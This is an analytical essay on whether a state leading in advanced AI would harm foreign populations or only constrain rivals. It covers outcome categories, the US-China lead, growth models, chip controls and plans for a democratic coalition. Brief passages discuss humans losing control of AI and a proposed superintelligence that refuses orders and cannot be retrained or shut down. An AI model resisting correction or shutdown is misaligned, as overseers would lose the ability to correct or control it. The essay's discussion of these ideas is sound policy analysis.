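# Would a state that controls advanced AI harm foreign populations or only constrain its rivals?

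## The question and the outcomes it distinguishes

Companies in the United States and China build most of the world's strongest artificial intelligence (AI). In May 2025 the United States had about 75 percent of the world's large-scale computing power for AI and China about 15 percent, according to Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*. Roughly four in five people live in neither country. If one of the two governments got so far ahead that other states could no longer resist it, those people would have no vote in its decisions and perhaps no defence against them. Some writers who take this prospect seriously predict that the leading government would stop its rivals from threatening it and otherwise leave foreigners alone. Others predict that it would conquer foreign peoples, exploit them or abandon them.

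Tomás B. (2025), a citizen of neither the United States nor China, raised the question in *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, a short post on the online forum LessWrong. (CCP stands for the Chinese Communist Party, USG for the United States government and AGI for artificial general intelligence.) He had noticed that prominent people in American AI treat it as an axiom that an American AGI would be better than a Chinese one. He had in mind Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman and former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. He asked whether anyone had justified the axiom, and what his own life would be like under each country's AGI.

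Many of the replies to *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* compared the two political systems. One reader objected that people who call a Chinese AGI worse seldom say for whom it would be worse. The objection has some merit. In *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?*, another non-American writer estimates that average welfare under Chinese leadership might be fairly high, and discounts the persecution of minorities because they would make up so little of the future population. The writer still prefers an American lead. But average welfare can be high even if foreign peoples fare terribly, so it is the wrong measure for Tomás B.'s question.

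Non-citizens have already experienced the problem on a small scale. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order covered foreigners living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees, and Anthropic could comply only by switching the models off for everyone. Fortune (2026) reported that the Commerce Department had used its export-control powers, which Congress wrote for national security.

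AGI means AI that can do nearly all the mental work people can do. Researchers differ slightly on whose abilities it must match. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a well-educated adult, while *From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), uses the median human. Superintelligence means AI far better than the best humans at almost every mental task. Genewein and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, set a higher standard, under which a superintelligence would reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who had ten years to work on a single problem. They add that it would still face physical and mathematical limits, so even a government that owned one could not do whatever it wanted to another country.

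Frontier AI means the most capable AI systems at a given time, and the leading state is the government that controls them. Its lead might be a matter of months, or it might be large enough to achieve complete world domination, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage.

### Whether the government controls its AI

Asking what a leading state would do with its AI assumes that the government controls the AI. Many researchers doubt this, for two unrelated reasons.

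One possible outcome is that no state will control advanced AI. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* gives three possible endings for a race to superintelligence: one state wins, the great powers go to war, or humans permanently lose control of the AI. In IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, a 2026 survey of national security professionals, 33 percent expected AI to be operating irreversibly beyond human control within ten years. More than 71,000 people have signed the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and controllably. The signatures are better evidence of alarm than of likelihood, and AI researchers appear less alarmed. Only 3 percent of respondents in Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* named existential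 risk as a worry. But even malicious use, one of the most common answers, drew only 11 percent, and more respondents worried about controlling future systems than named existential risk.

The other doubt concerns companies. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future*, 75 percent of respondents expected nonstate actors to gain leverage over the state. Segal points out that private laboratories hold the ability to build frontier models and most of the insight into their weaknesses. He considers it an open question whether the firms or the state should govern AI, and cites the dispute in which the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk while the company's model was supporting American operations in Iran. Anthropic obeyed the June 2026 order within hours, which is evidence that the government has power over the firms. But the order shows only that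 the government can make a firm withhold a model, which is a lesser power than directing what the model does against its builders' wishes.

If the leading state does not control its AI, the danger no longer comes from a foreign government, and the state's own citizens face it too. Predictions about states only make sense on the assumption that they have control, even for someone who thinks that assumption will probably fail.

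### Five outcomes

"Harm" and "constrain" are too loose to test against anything. Between them they cover five outcomes that a foreign population would experience very differently.

Containment is limiting what a rival state can do to others, without ruling its people. American controls on the export of advanced AI chips are a current example. The essay *China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse* credits shortages of chips with keeping China behind, but Chinese officials still decide how to run China. (They have even turned down some Nvidia chips that Washington had cleared for sale, preferring to build up their own industry.)

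Regime change goes further: it replaces another country's government by force, covert action or pressure, as the American-led invasion of Iraq did in 2003.

Domination is lasting rule over a foreign people, or extraction from them, against their will. For example, Japan annexed Korea in 1910 and ruled it until 1945.

Mass harm means killing or ruining large numbers of foreign civilians, whether as an aim or as an accepted consequence. On one night in March 1945, American bombers burned much of Tokyo and killed about 100,000 people, most of them civilians. Historians can debate whether the planners wanted those deaths or merely accepted them, but the raid counts as mass harm either way.

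Neglect is the least familiar of the five outcomes because it involves no attack. It leaves foreign populations without income, protection or influence. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes a future in which the United States produces 99 percent of the world's output and countries such as Britain depend on its goodwill for access to the technology. In the gentler version, Britons are very rich by today's standards and free of American interference, but have little influence over anything important beyond their borders. In a harsher version, AI does the work foreigners used to be paid for, and nobody in the leading state feels obliged to replace their wages.

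The five can overlap. The invasion of Iraq began as regime change, turned into an occupation and cost a great many civilian lives.

The hardest distinction to draw is between containment and domination. Suppose a leading state uses AI to break into a rival's command systems and disable its missiles. This is containment, because the rival can no longer threaten its neighbours but its government still governs. The leading state then sends inspectors to make sure nobody rebuilds the missiles, which is more intrusive but has the same purpose. Next it caps the rival's military spending. To enforce the cap, the inspectors must read the whole budget, since missile money could be hidden in the health ministry's accounts, but they are still only searching for missiles. Once the leading state begins to decide how much the health ministry may spend on hospitals, it has crossed into domination, because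 hospitals threaten no one and controlling them means controlling the people who use them. The distinction also depends on how long the arrangement lasts and whether the people under it have any way to end it.

Something close to this happened in Venezuela in 2026, without superintelligence. On 3 January American forces seized the president, Nicolás Maduro. Later that month the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said in his *Testimony before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee* (2026) that "we did not occupy a country". Semafor's *Rubio says Venezuela will submit its budgets to the US* (2026) reported that, at the same hearing, he said Caracas would submit a monthly budget and Washington's review would determine how it could spend its oil money. The money was to go first to basic services such as policing and health care, and Rubio described the control as short-term, according to Fortune's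 *Rubio confirms oil sales from Venezuela will get deposited into U.S.-controlled account* (2026). Five months after the seizure, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Took Over Venezuela's Oil Industry* found the same ruling elites in place under an interim president, Delcy Rodríguez, who had won diplomatic recognition and sanctions relief in return for her cooperation.

This is a poor example of regime change, since the United States removed one man and left his colleagues in place. It also goes beyond containment, because reviewing another country's spending on police and clinics does more than guard against attack. It is not a plain case of domination, because Rubio promised it would be brief and Rodríguez agreed to it. But the definition depends on the will of the people, and the agreement is weaker evidence of that than it seems, because it came from a government whose president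 American forces had just seized. The classification therefore depends heavily on the promise. If the reviews were still going on years later, "domination" would be the right word, even if no American soldiers were in the country.

### Three fears about losing the race

Most public argument about a leading state is a warning that China must not win. Arjun Panickssery's *China Derangement Syndrome* collects several such warnings and finds that they shift between three predictions. China might overthrow Western governments, perhaps while coming to dominate the world. It might instead win as the United States won the Cold War, through wealth and prestige, so that other countries voluntarily copy its institutions. Or it might only become safe from being overthrown itself, whereas an American victory would let Washington replace the Chinese government.

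A single phrase can combine two different outcomes, as when Altman warned of authoritarian states using AI to "cement and expand their power". A government cements its power at home and expands it over others, and it could easily do one without the other.

Each prediction needs its own evidence. To show that China would overthrow distant governments, one would look at its bases abroad, its history of backing coups and its leaders' stated aims. Panickssery thinks that record counts against the prediction. Even if he is right, the record has no bearing on whether other countries will come to imitate China, which depends on growth, trade and reputation. (A Gallup poll cited in *China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse* found negative net approval around the world for both powers.) Evidence that Chinese police use AI to watch dissidents supports the prediction that the regime will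 become harder to remove. Writers often offer it as proof that China would conquer other countries, but that argument requires them to add and defend another premise, for instance that rulers who feel secure at home grow bolder abroad.

Panickssery's third category also combines two different fears. He puts Amodei there for warning that AI could let autocracies repress their citizens in ways "extremely difficult to reform or overthrow". As quoted, Amodei fears for people living under autocracies, such as the people of China, who might themselves want the regime gone. The other fear is that the United States would lose the option of toppling the Chinese government, which has the awkward implication that the United States would use a lead in AI for regime change.

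The three predictions have very different consequences for someone in Kenya or Brazil. Overthrow by China is regime change or worse, and could happen in their country. Chinese prestige is none of the five outcomes, because people who copy China out of admiration aren't forced to. A government in Beijing that can't be removed is a catastrophe for many Chinese people but may leave Kenyans much as they were.

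### Could, would, and what would stop it

A prediction that a leading state will harm foreigners also combines three claims: that the state could, that it would want to, and that nothing would stop it. People often prove one and assume the rest. A commenter on Panickssery's essay argued that if China had a monopoly on superintelligence and could take over the world with almost no downside, "obviously they would do so". The commenter infers that China would want to do this from the premise that it could. That may be correct, but it relies on a theory about how states behave, and a state that could have conquered a neighbour but did not would be evidence against that theory.

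*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* discusses ability and restraint at length. It describes the "Vassal's Wager", a strategy in which a weaker country sides with one superpower and hopes to keep its sovereignty after that superpower wins. The weaker country would then have no recourse against anything its patron did. The wager depends on what the patron would want to do, which is a separate matter from ability and restraint.

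Forethought addresses all three. It expects superintelligence to give the United States overwhelming military and economic power. Its optimistic view is that seizing other nations is not an important American goal, but it does not rely on this and looks for restraints: allies could withhold chipmaking equipment, keep nuclear weapons that would survive a first strike, or demand the means to destroy American data centres if Washington broke its word. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) relies more on countries shaping and deploying AI to suit their own interests, though Segal warns that they may never catch up if AI begins to improve itself.

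Forethought's last safeguard is a superintelligence designed to refuse any order to crush other countries. This would work only if the American government could not retrain the system, replace it or switch it off. Forethought concedes that the government might think this insane. The leading state would also no longer fully control its own AI, so the firmest protection for foreigners would contradict the question's assumption that a state controls advanced AI.

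Finally, the outcomes differ in the intent they require. Domination requires a government that means to rule another country or extract resources from it. Mass harm requires only a government that wants something else and accepts the deaths. Neglect requires no hostile intent, so even good evidence that a leading state bears foreigners no ill will cannot rule it out.

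## How much power a lead in AI would give

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as one that would let a state dominate the world. The definition applies whether or not the state ever uses the advantage, and however many people might die if it did.

One of the two main ways a lead in AI could give a state power over others is by making it able to defeat or disarm them all. Mateusz's *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* (2025), written at the research group Convergence Analysis, finds this idea in Amodei's phrase "robust military superiority" and in Aschenbrenner's "decisive economic and military advantage". Many people who want the United States to race expect the advantage to come from recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over AI research and each generation of systems builds a better one. A government that began this process a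 few months before its rivals might soon have weapons that they could not build for decades.

On the economic route, the leading state outgrows other countries without attacking them, until it produces nearly everything and they are too poor by comparison to resist it.

### The American lead in late 2026

The best American models are a few months ahead of the best Chinese ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long downloadable models took to match the scores of closed models. On 3 December 2026, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group with its own index of model capability, found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. The lag may soon grow. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) gives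 a figure of up to nine months and attributes it to export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training one model on the outputs of another).

Estimates of the American lead differ partly because progress comes in jumps. A new Chinese model rarely matches the score of an earlier American one exactly, as the newsletter writer scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. Analysts have to compare it with the American model scoring just above or just below it, or fit smooth curves to both countries' results.

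Percentages are even harder to interpret. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence analysts put the performance gap at 6 percent in June. But Caixin Global (2026) had reported in April that Stanford's AI Index found a gap of only 2.7 percent. In October the state-owned China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave about 3 percent, also as a record low. These figures clearly come from different measures. And if both countries' models get nearly everything right on a test, a 3 percent gap is little evidence of which country could design a better missile.

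The gap in computing power is much wider. In *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, puts American firms' share at roughly 70 percent and Chinese firms' at 10 percent, close to Segal's figures. If AI comes to do most AI research, the country with more chips will in effect have more researchers, so this ratio may matter more than the 93-day gap.

The value of a 93-day lead also depends on the speed of progress. At today's speed, a rival three months behind can still defend itself. If AI made research a hundred times faster, a 93-day lead would equal about 25 years of progress at today's speed, roughly the gap between the biplanes of 1919 and the first jet fighters. Nobody knows whether research will speed up that much. A speedup would also be slow to appear in the published comparisons, which cover only released models and would not include a breakthrough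 that a laboratory kept secret.

### Could one country outgrow the rest?

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson examines how a lead in AI could give a country power through economic growth, though he says he holds his conclusions lightly. In recent history, countries have doubled their output roughly every 30 years. When two economies grow at the same steady rate, the ratio of their sizes stays constant.

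Davidson expects AGI to change this, provided that machines can do physical work as well as mental work. At present a country can't simply spend its output on making more workers. With AGI and robots it could, and the additional workers would produce more output, which would pay for still more workers. He represents the resulting growth with this equation:

Y(t) = Y0/(1 − kY0t)

Y0 is a country's starting output, t is time in years, and k sets the strength of the feedback. Under this equation, a country's growth rate at any moment equals k times its output, so bigger economies grow faster.

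Suppose k is 0.001 and two countries start with outputs of 30 and 20. At first they grow by 3 and 2 percent a year, which looks like ordinary growth.

| Years passed | Larger country | Smaller country | Larger country's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 20 | 60% |
| 20 | 75 | 33 | 69% |
| 30 | 300 | 50 | 86% |
| 33 | 3,000 | 59 | 98% |

For twenty years the smaller country might not notice anything alarming. Then the larger country's output grows tenfold in three years. Four months later the equation gives it infinite output, which is impossible, so the equation can apply only until technology or resources run out. Davidson calls the scenario unrealistic in many respects and notes that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.

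One of his objections is that countries trade, so the unit that matters is the trading bloc. The United States produces about 25 percent of world output, and if it stopped trading with other countries, they could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country or bloc must therefore start with more than half of world output to outgrow the rest of the world.

Davidson thinks the United States could come to produce more than half of world output. Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take the American share to about 70 percent. This calculation only makes sense if the eightfold rise applies to the ratio between American output and everyone else's, now 25 to 75, since eight times a 25 percent share would be 200 percent. Multiplying the American side of the ratio by eight gives 200 to 75, or 73 percent of the total. A single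 precedent is weak evidence for an eightfold rise, but anything more than a threefold rise in the ratio would take the United States past half. China might also pass half if it led in AI, and the United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

The next objection is that no country is self-sufficient. Essential steps in chipmaking take place in many countries, and the United States could not soon replace ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print the most advanced chips. Davidson replies that the leader could withstand the loss of trade. If ending trade cut every country's output to a third, the leader would still have more than half of what remained, and with output doubling every year or faster, it would soon recover. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw to get better terms.

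This reply assumes that every country loses the same share of its output. Suppose the leader has 55 percent of world output and loses two-thirds of it, while the others lose only half of theirs. The leader then has about 45 percent of what remains, and the rest of the world can outgrow it. A leader that started with 70 percent would still have a majority after the same losses.

Davidson has no such confident answer to technological diffusion, the spread of an invention beyond its makers. Copying is easier than inventing, which is how Japan and China grew faster than the United States for much of the twentieth century. AI seems particularly easy to copy. Davidson says one graph published when OpenAI announced its o1 model in 2024 made similar systems much easier to reproduce. The Chinese company DeepSeek built on American training techniques to make its R1 model. Companies that sell access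 to a model also give foreign developers outputs to train on. The Modern War Institute at West Point, the US Army's academy, estimates that rivals once needed years or decades to replicate a discovery and now need months or even weeks.

The leader's own companies would spread the technology too. An American AI company could supply superhuman engineering advice, but most of the world's factories, workers and raw materials are abroad, so it would make a lot of money by telling a German manufacturer how to build better robots. Those robots would then build the next generation in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to ban profitable sales, making Americans poorer in the short term to raise their share of later output.

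Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it made a concerted effort to stop the technology from spreading. He can imagine a small group making that effort after seizing power in the United States and running the country with obedient AI. He thinks it more likely that the United States and its allies would extend their chip controls and shut out authoritarian countries. The crackdown on distillation is a step in the same direction, although slowing a rival is a much smaller project than outgrowing it.

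He may be overrating diffusion. If only the leader has superhuman AI, new inventions could arrive a hundred times faster than before while German engineers still take a year to understand a robot they have taken apart. By then the robot would be obsolete. But if the Germans have AI almost as good as the leader's, their copying will speed up too. Whether followers can keep up therefore depends on how good their own AI is when growth takes off, and on whether the leader still sells them access to its best systems.

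A bloc that kept its technology from spreading would have another reason to hesitate, because if 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson thinks a common ideology such as democracy might hold the members together, and that a single country's government could stop part of its own economy from breaking away.

Even an enormous economic lead might fade once technology reached its limits and other countries caught up. The leading country could prevent this by taking unclaimed resources, above all in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country with 90 percent of world output that took 90 percent of the solar system would make its lead permanent. Davidson leaves open whether a country with only 60 percent of output could take more than a proportional share.

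*Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma's (2026) study for the research organisation RAND, asks a similar question but makes weaker assumptions about what the leader does. His model tracks the gaps between a leader and a follower in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and how much hardware they own. Better AI attracts more users, its use generates experience that improves it further, and the profits buy more hardware. Sytsma ran the model with thousands of combinations of assumptions, and the results fell into two patterns: in some runs, copying and slow investment eroded the lead, while in others the feedback passed a threshold and even a modest lead grew into extreme dominance.

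Davidson's leader has to deliberately block copying, whereas Sytsma's can pull away through ordinary use and reinvestment, without AI that improves itself. Contributors to the law and security site Lawfare doubt that this commercial feedback is so strong, because AI products show few network effects (where a product becomes more valuable as more people use it). Sytsma also assumes that AGI can fully replace human labour and that its owners never lose control of it, and he does not present his results as a forecast. His "decisive economic advantage" is also weaker than Bostrom's term, since it means that a rival can no longer compete, which is still some way from being ruled.

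### From a lead to control over others

Mateusz distinguishes two claims that advocates of racing tend to conflate. The theoretical claim is that some possible AI would give a superpower a decisive strategic advantage. The practical claim is that the United States can build such an AI under present conditions, and soon enough to justify the investment. Mateusz doubts the practical claim, and a reader could share those doubts while accepting the theoretical one.

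Those doubts rest partly on history. The United States was far more powerful than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, and Mateusz judges all three wars abject failures. Iraq is a weak example, since American forces removed Saddam Hussein's government within weeks and failed only at building what they wanted in its place. More importantly, all three wars killed very large numbers of local people, so although they are good evidence that a much stronger state can fail to control a country, they give no reason to think it can't ruin one.

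Mateusz's other example is North Sentinel, a small island in the Bay of Bengal whose inhabitants, at most a few hundred people with stone-age technology, have met outsiders with violence. Despite the enormous technological gap, they have not come under anyone's influence. But India, which claims the island, could easily take it and chooses to keep visitors away instead. Mateusz concedes that industrial countries have nothing to gain there, so the islanders' independence reflects other states' lack of motive more than a lack of power.

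Mateusz's standard is whether a state can impose its values at an "acceptable moral cost". By that standard, the lead a government needs depends on how much harm it finds acceptable, so a government willing to kill a million foreigners needs a smaller lead than one that isn't.

Nuclear weapons are a more serious obstacle than guerrillas or islanders. North Korea's economy is tiny beside America's, yet the United States cannot dictate to it, because North Korea could threaten to destroy cities in reply. Davidson deliberately leaves out military matters, so his argument does not address nuclear deterrence. A country that produced 99 percent of the world's output might eventually be able to find every missile submarine and shoot down every warhead. But until it was nearly certain it could do so, attacking a nuclear power would risk the lives of its own population.

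Mateusz gives reasons to doubt that hacking would be a safer way to disarm a rival. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, took years to prepare, and much of that work was gathering intelligence about the target. AI that writes excellent attack code would not necessarily be good at this. China also has more and better-educated technical staff than Iran had.

Nuclear deterrence protects people unevenly. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and more than half of the world's population lives in other countries. Some countries without them, such as Germany and Japan, rely on American weapons, which would not protect them against the United States.

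Policy analysts who take the AI race seriously have also questioned what winning it would bring. Andrew Lohn's *Artificial Intelligence in Competition*, published in September 2026 by CSET, a research group at Georgetown University, argues that a country must have good AI, use it, gain a specific advantage from it, and have a plan for turning that advantage into victory while an opponent tries to stop it. Lohn expects AI to be decisive in some cases, but he expects bottlenecks outside AI and the opponent's countermeasures to limit how many, and he thinks the lead may be too small and brief to be decisive.

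One possible plan Lohn describes is dominance, in which the stronger side enforces its will and the weaker side has little recourse. He considers this the main American approach to AI so far. Another is denial, which means keeping an opponent from reaching its goals, as the United States tries to do with export controls. Denial is close to containment. Lohn applies the word "dominance" to companies as well as countries, so his use of it isn't evidence that the United States wants to rule anyone.

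*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, assumes that AGI will arrive but concludes that it would not automatically make a country dominant. AGI would have to do specific valuable tasks at a lower cost than the alternatives, and losing control of it could harm the country that built it. The paper also advises the American government to prepare to steal or reverse engineer AGI if China gets it first. China can presumably prepare to do the same, which is another reason to expect AGI to spread.

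Kahl forecasts that neither country will win outright. American firms would keep the best models and the most advanced services, while Chinese firms would spread slightly weaker, cheaper technology around the world and build AI into factories and machines, an outcome he calls an asymmetric form of AI bipolarity. AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* also describes the competition as too close for either side to pull far ahead. A close race would be better for third countries than a single leader, since a government that Washington cut off could turn to Beijing. But both forecasts extrapolate from a race whose speed still depends in large part on humans, so they are a better guide to the next few years than to a period in which AI does most of the research.

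### Three sizes of lead

A small lead is a lead of months at roughly today's pace of AI progress. It gives a government better tools, but other major powers can still resist. A strong state could do most of the same harm without it. The United States did not need superior AI to seize Venezuela's president, and its chip controls depend more on its position in the supply chain than on its models. A small lead does allow a mild form of neglect, such as cutting foreigners off from the newest systems, as the United States did in June 2026.

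A state with a large but resistible lead could win most wars, though with serious harm to itself, or get its way in most negotiations. Mateusz imagines a United States that could defeat all the BRICS countries (a group that includes China, Russia and India) but would suffer sizable losses. Such a state could try to contain China by sabotage. Attempting regime change could cause mass harm, and Mateusz thinks a war with China might kill more people than any previous war. Countries without nuclear weapons would be more vulnerable, because a lead that China could resist might be decisive against Kenya. Regime change and domination would therefore become feasible in weak countries long before strong ones.

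Russia's nuclear arsenal can deter an invasion, but it can't protect Russians from neglect, because it can't make anyone hire Russian workers or buy Russian goods. If Davidson's growth argument is right, a country could remain unconquerable and still lose nearly all its economic importance.

A decisive lead makes all five outcomes possible everywhere. It would also allow containment with far fewer deaths, since a state that could disable every foreign missile without killing anyone would have no military reason to bomb cities. Whether foreign populations were treated this way or worse would depend on what the leading state wanted.

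## The case that a leading state would only constrain its rivals

The case for expecting restraint rests on self-interest, so it doesn't require the leading state to care about foreigners. It has four premises and a conclusion:

1. States want security before anything else.
2. Only rivals with comparable power threaten a leading state's security.
3. Ruling foreigners is costly.
4. Trade with foreigners pays.
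5. Therefore a leading state will disarm its rivals or slow them down, and will leave foreign populations alone.

None of the premises depends on the leading state being a democracy. If they hold for every state, people outside China and the United States would have little reason to care which of the two led. Most people who want the United States to lead would reject that conclusion, so they must think something besides self-interest restrains a democracy.

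### Security and the sources of threat

The main reason to accept the first premise, that states put security first, is that a government that can't protect its country may lose everything else it values. But such a state also wants other things, and a decisive lead would give it security. The premise is therefore a better guide to a state under threat than to one that nobody can threaten. CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy*, which recommends a foreign policy of restraint, argues that nuclear deterrence and Russia's relative decline already make the United States secure, and that China's pursuit of AI dominance is not an existential threat. If so, when the United States seized Venezuela's president in January 2026, it was already secure.

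A defender of the argument can reply that secure states mostly want wealth, which they can get more cheaply by trade than by conquest. The first premise then depends on the third and fourth. The reply also leaves out aims that trade can't satisfy, such as spreading a religion or a political system.

The second premise describes today's world fairly well, since Kenya, for example, could do little damage to the United States. Advanced AI might change that. Once a company publishes a model for anyone to download, users can remove its safeguards. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on the competition with China, complains that Chinese companies often publish models with dangerous uses in this way. If such a model could help a few people design a pandemic virus, the leading state would have a security reason to watch every country with a large data centre, including those far too weak to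 be rivals.

The leading state might defend itself instead of watching foreign populations. Anthropic reports that the Firefox browser's developers used its Mythos Preview model to fix more security bugs in one month of 2026 than they fixed in all of 2025. Defence looks harder in biology, where Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, expects attackers to have a strong advantage. So even if the second premise holds for AI-assisted hacking, it may fail because of AI-assisted disease.

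### The price of ruling foreigners

The third and fourth premises fit together in a simple test. A state subjugates another country only if

G > O + T + R

Here G is what the state expects to gain, O is the cost of occupation, T is the value of the trade it would lose, and R is the probability of retaliation multiplied by the damage it would do.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a state would gain 100 from conquest. Occupation would cost 60, lost trade would cost 50, and a 10 percent chance of retaliation that would do 500 in damage adds an expected cost of 50. The costs total 160, so the state would lose 60 by conquering. Even if occupation became free, the remaining costs would be 100 and the state would only break even.

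Refusing to sell advanced chips to a rival can pass the same test. The gain is smaller, say 40 in extra security, but the state doesn't have to occupy any territory. It loses 5 to inspections and prosecutions, 15 in chip sales, and 10 to the rival's expected retaliation, for a total of 30. A purely selfish government would turn down the conquest and impose the chip ban, as the argument predicts.

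The chip ban is worth imposing only if the rival reacts mildly. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* suggests that a country might threaten sabotage rather than cede power to a rival on the verge of superintelligence. If the risk of sabotage raised expected retaliation from 10 to 25, the ban would cost 45 and no longer be justified.

Neither calculation includes foreigners' losses, so a chip ban would be equally worthwhile to the state whether they lost 1,000 or nothing. RAND's *The Strategist's Dilemma* argues that national leaders have special duties to their own citizens but also a duty to prevent grave harm to people of any nationality. A leader who took the second duty seriously would count foreigners' losses against a policy. The argument from self-interest can't rely on leaders doing so, which means it gives a reason to spare foreigners only as long as harming them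 is unprofitable.

AI might make conquest profitable by making occupation less expensive. Anthropic points out that authoritarian governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and that powerful AI may remove this need. It is writing about the Chinese government's rule at home, but a foreign occupier would benefit too, because machines could replace soldiers who might be killed or refuse to fire on a crowd.

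The strongest argument that advanced AI would not encourage conquest is that it would reduce the gains. If robots can build factories at home for almost nothing, a state has little reason to seize someone else's. Land and minerals would keep their value, however, and might become more valuable as other goods became cheap. Whether conquest would be worthwhile therefore depends on whether AI reduces the gains faster than it makes conquest easier, and nobody has a good way to predict that.

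Trade raises a similar difficulty, because a leading state gains from it only while foreigners have something worth buying, and a state with superintelligence might automate nearly its whole economy. Economists usually answer with comparative advantage, the principle that a country that is better at making everything still gains by concentrating on what it does best and buying the rest. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary does better to operate and let him type. But the gain from trade could be tiny, and the secretary's wage could be too low to live on. Amodei, writing about job losses, suspects that AI may move too fast for comparative advantage to protect workers.

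If trade did stop being profitable, the leading state might stop buying foreign goods rather than invade. That would fit the argument's conclusion that foreign populations would be left alone, but people who live by exporting to the leading state could suffer from the neglect.

### Chip controls, the containment already in force

American controls on chip exports are an example of the restrained policy that the argument predicts. Three successive administrations have restricted China's access to the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. A laboratory with fewer chips can run fewer experiments, train smaller models and serve fewer customers. Anthropic cites a forecast that Huawei, a Chinese chipmaker, will produce 4 percent as much computing power as the American company Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories and would benefit from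 stricter controls, so its account warrants some caution. But it also reports that executives at leading Chinese laboratories call the chip shortage a chief constraint.

Chinese companies have found several ways around the controls. Prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the American server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their best models on restricted chips in Southeast Asian data centres. The controls do not prevent this because American law covers the sale of chips but not their remote use. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to close this gap, but the Senate had not passed the bill when Anthropic published its paper in May.

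So far the controls fit the argument well, since Washington has slowed a rival without trying to govern it. Closing the rental gap would fit it less well. To keep a rival from renting computers in Southeast Asia, the United States would have to supervise who uses them in countries that are not its rivals.

The controls also affect ordinary Chinese people. Chips that can train military software can also train software for discovering drugs. In the future that Anthropic hopes for, China doesn't gain the abilities of 2028's American models until 2029 or 2030, and the delay would presumably affect Chinese hospitals as well as the army. This is much milder than the broad trade sanctions that have led to civilian deaths, but a state still can't slow a rival's AI without slowing some harmless uses of it.

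Financial Radars' *For AI Safety, It's Time to Align With China* summarises the journalist Sebastian Mallaby's argument that Chinese firms have sidestepped the controls and that Washington should trade them for a joint effort with China to keep advanced AI out of dangerous hands. The effort would be modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It might make war between the two powers less likely, but it would also let their governments decide for everyone else who was dangerous.

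### What advocates of a democratic lead promise

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei described the best-known plan for a democratic lead in AI, which he calls the "entente". A coalition of democracies would secure the supply chain for powerful AI, build quickly, and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It would use AI to achieve military superiority, and would share AI's benefits with more and more countries in exchange for supporting its strategy to promote democracy. Eventually its worst adversaries would be so isolated that they would be better off accepting the same bargain than continuing to compete.

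The entente offers foreigners a share of the benefits if they meet political conditions. But the offer comes from the head of a company, who can't bind any government, and the plan gives outsiders no way to enforce it if the coalition keeps the benefits and uses its military superiority for something else.

Some supporters want the entente to do more than contain China. Corr (2025), in *Amodei’s AI Plan To Democratize China*, reads it as a plan for political change. Beijing would get AI's benefits only if it stopped its aggression against Taiwan, Japan and India and in the South China Sea. AI would then defeat Chinese censorship, and citizens who could read freely about democracy would build a movement strong enough to win reforms. Corr presents this as a peaceful process in which the Chinese people would make the final choice. But foreign governments would be breaking Beijing's control over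 information in the hope of changing its political system, which is closer to regime change than to containment.

Amodei makes a clearer promise in his June 2026 version, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Members of the coalition would share chips, defend one another, and each retain "full authority over its own affairs". Countries that aren't natural allies could join by meeting the coalition's standards, which include rejecting AI-powered repression. The coalition would put countries that stayed outside at a disadvantage, and could "contain and outcompete" governments that remained repressive.

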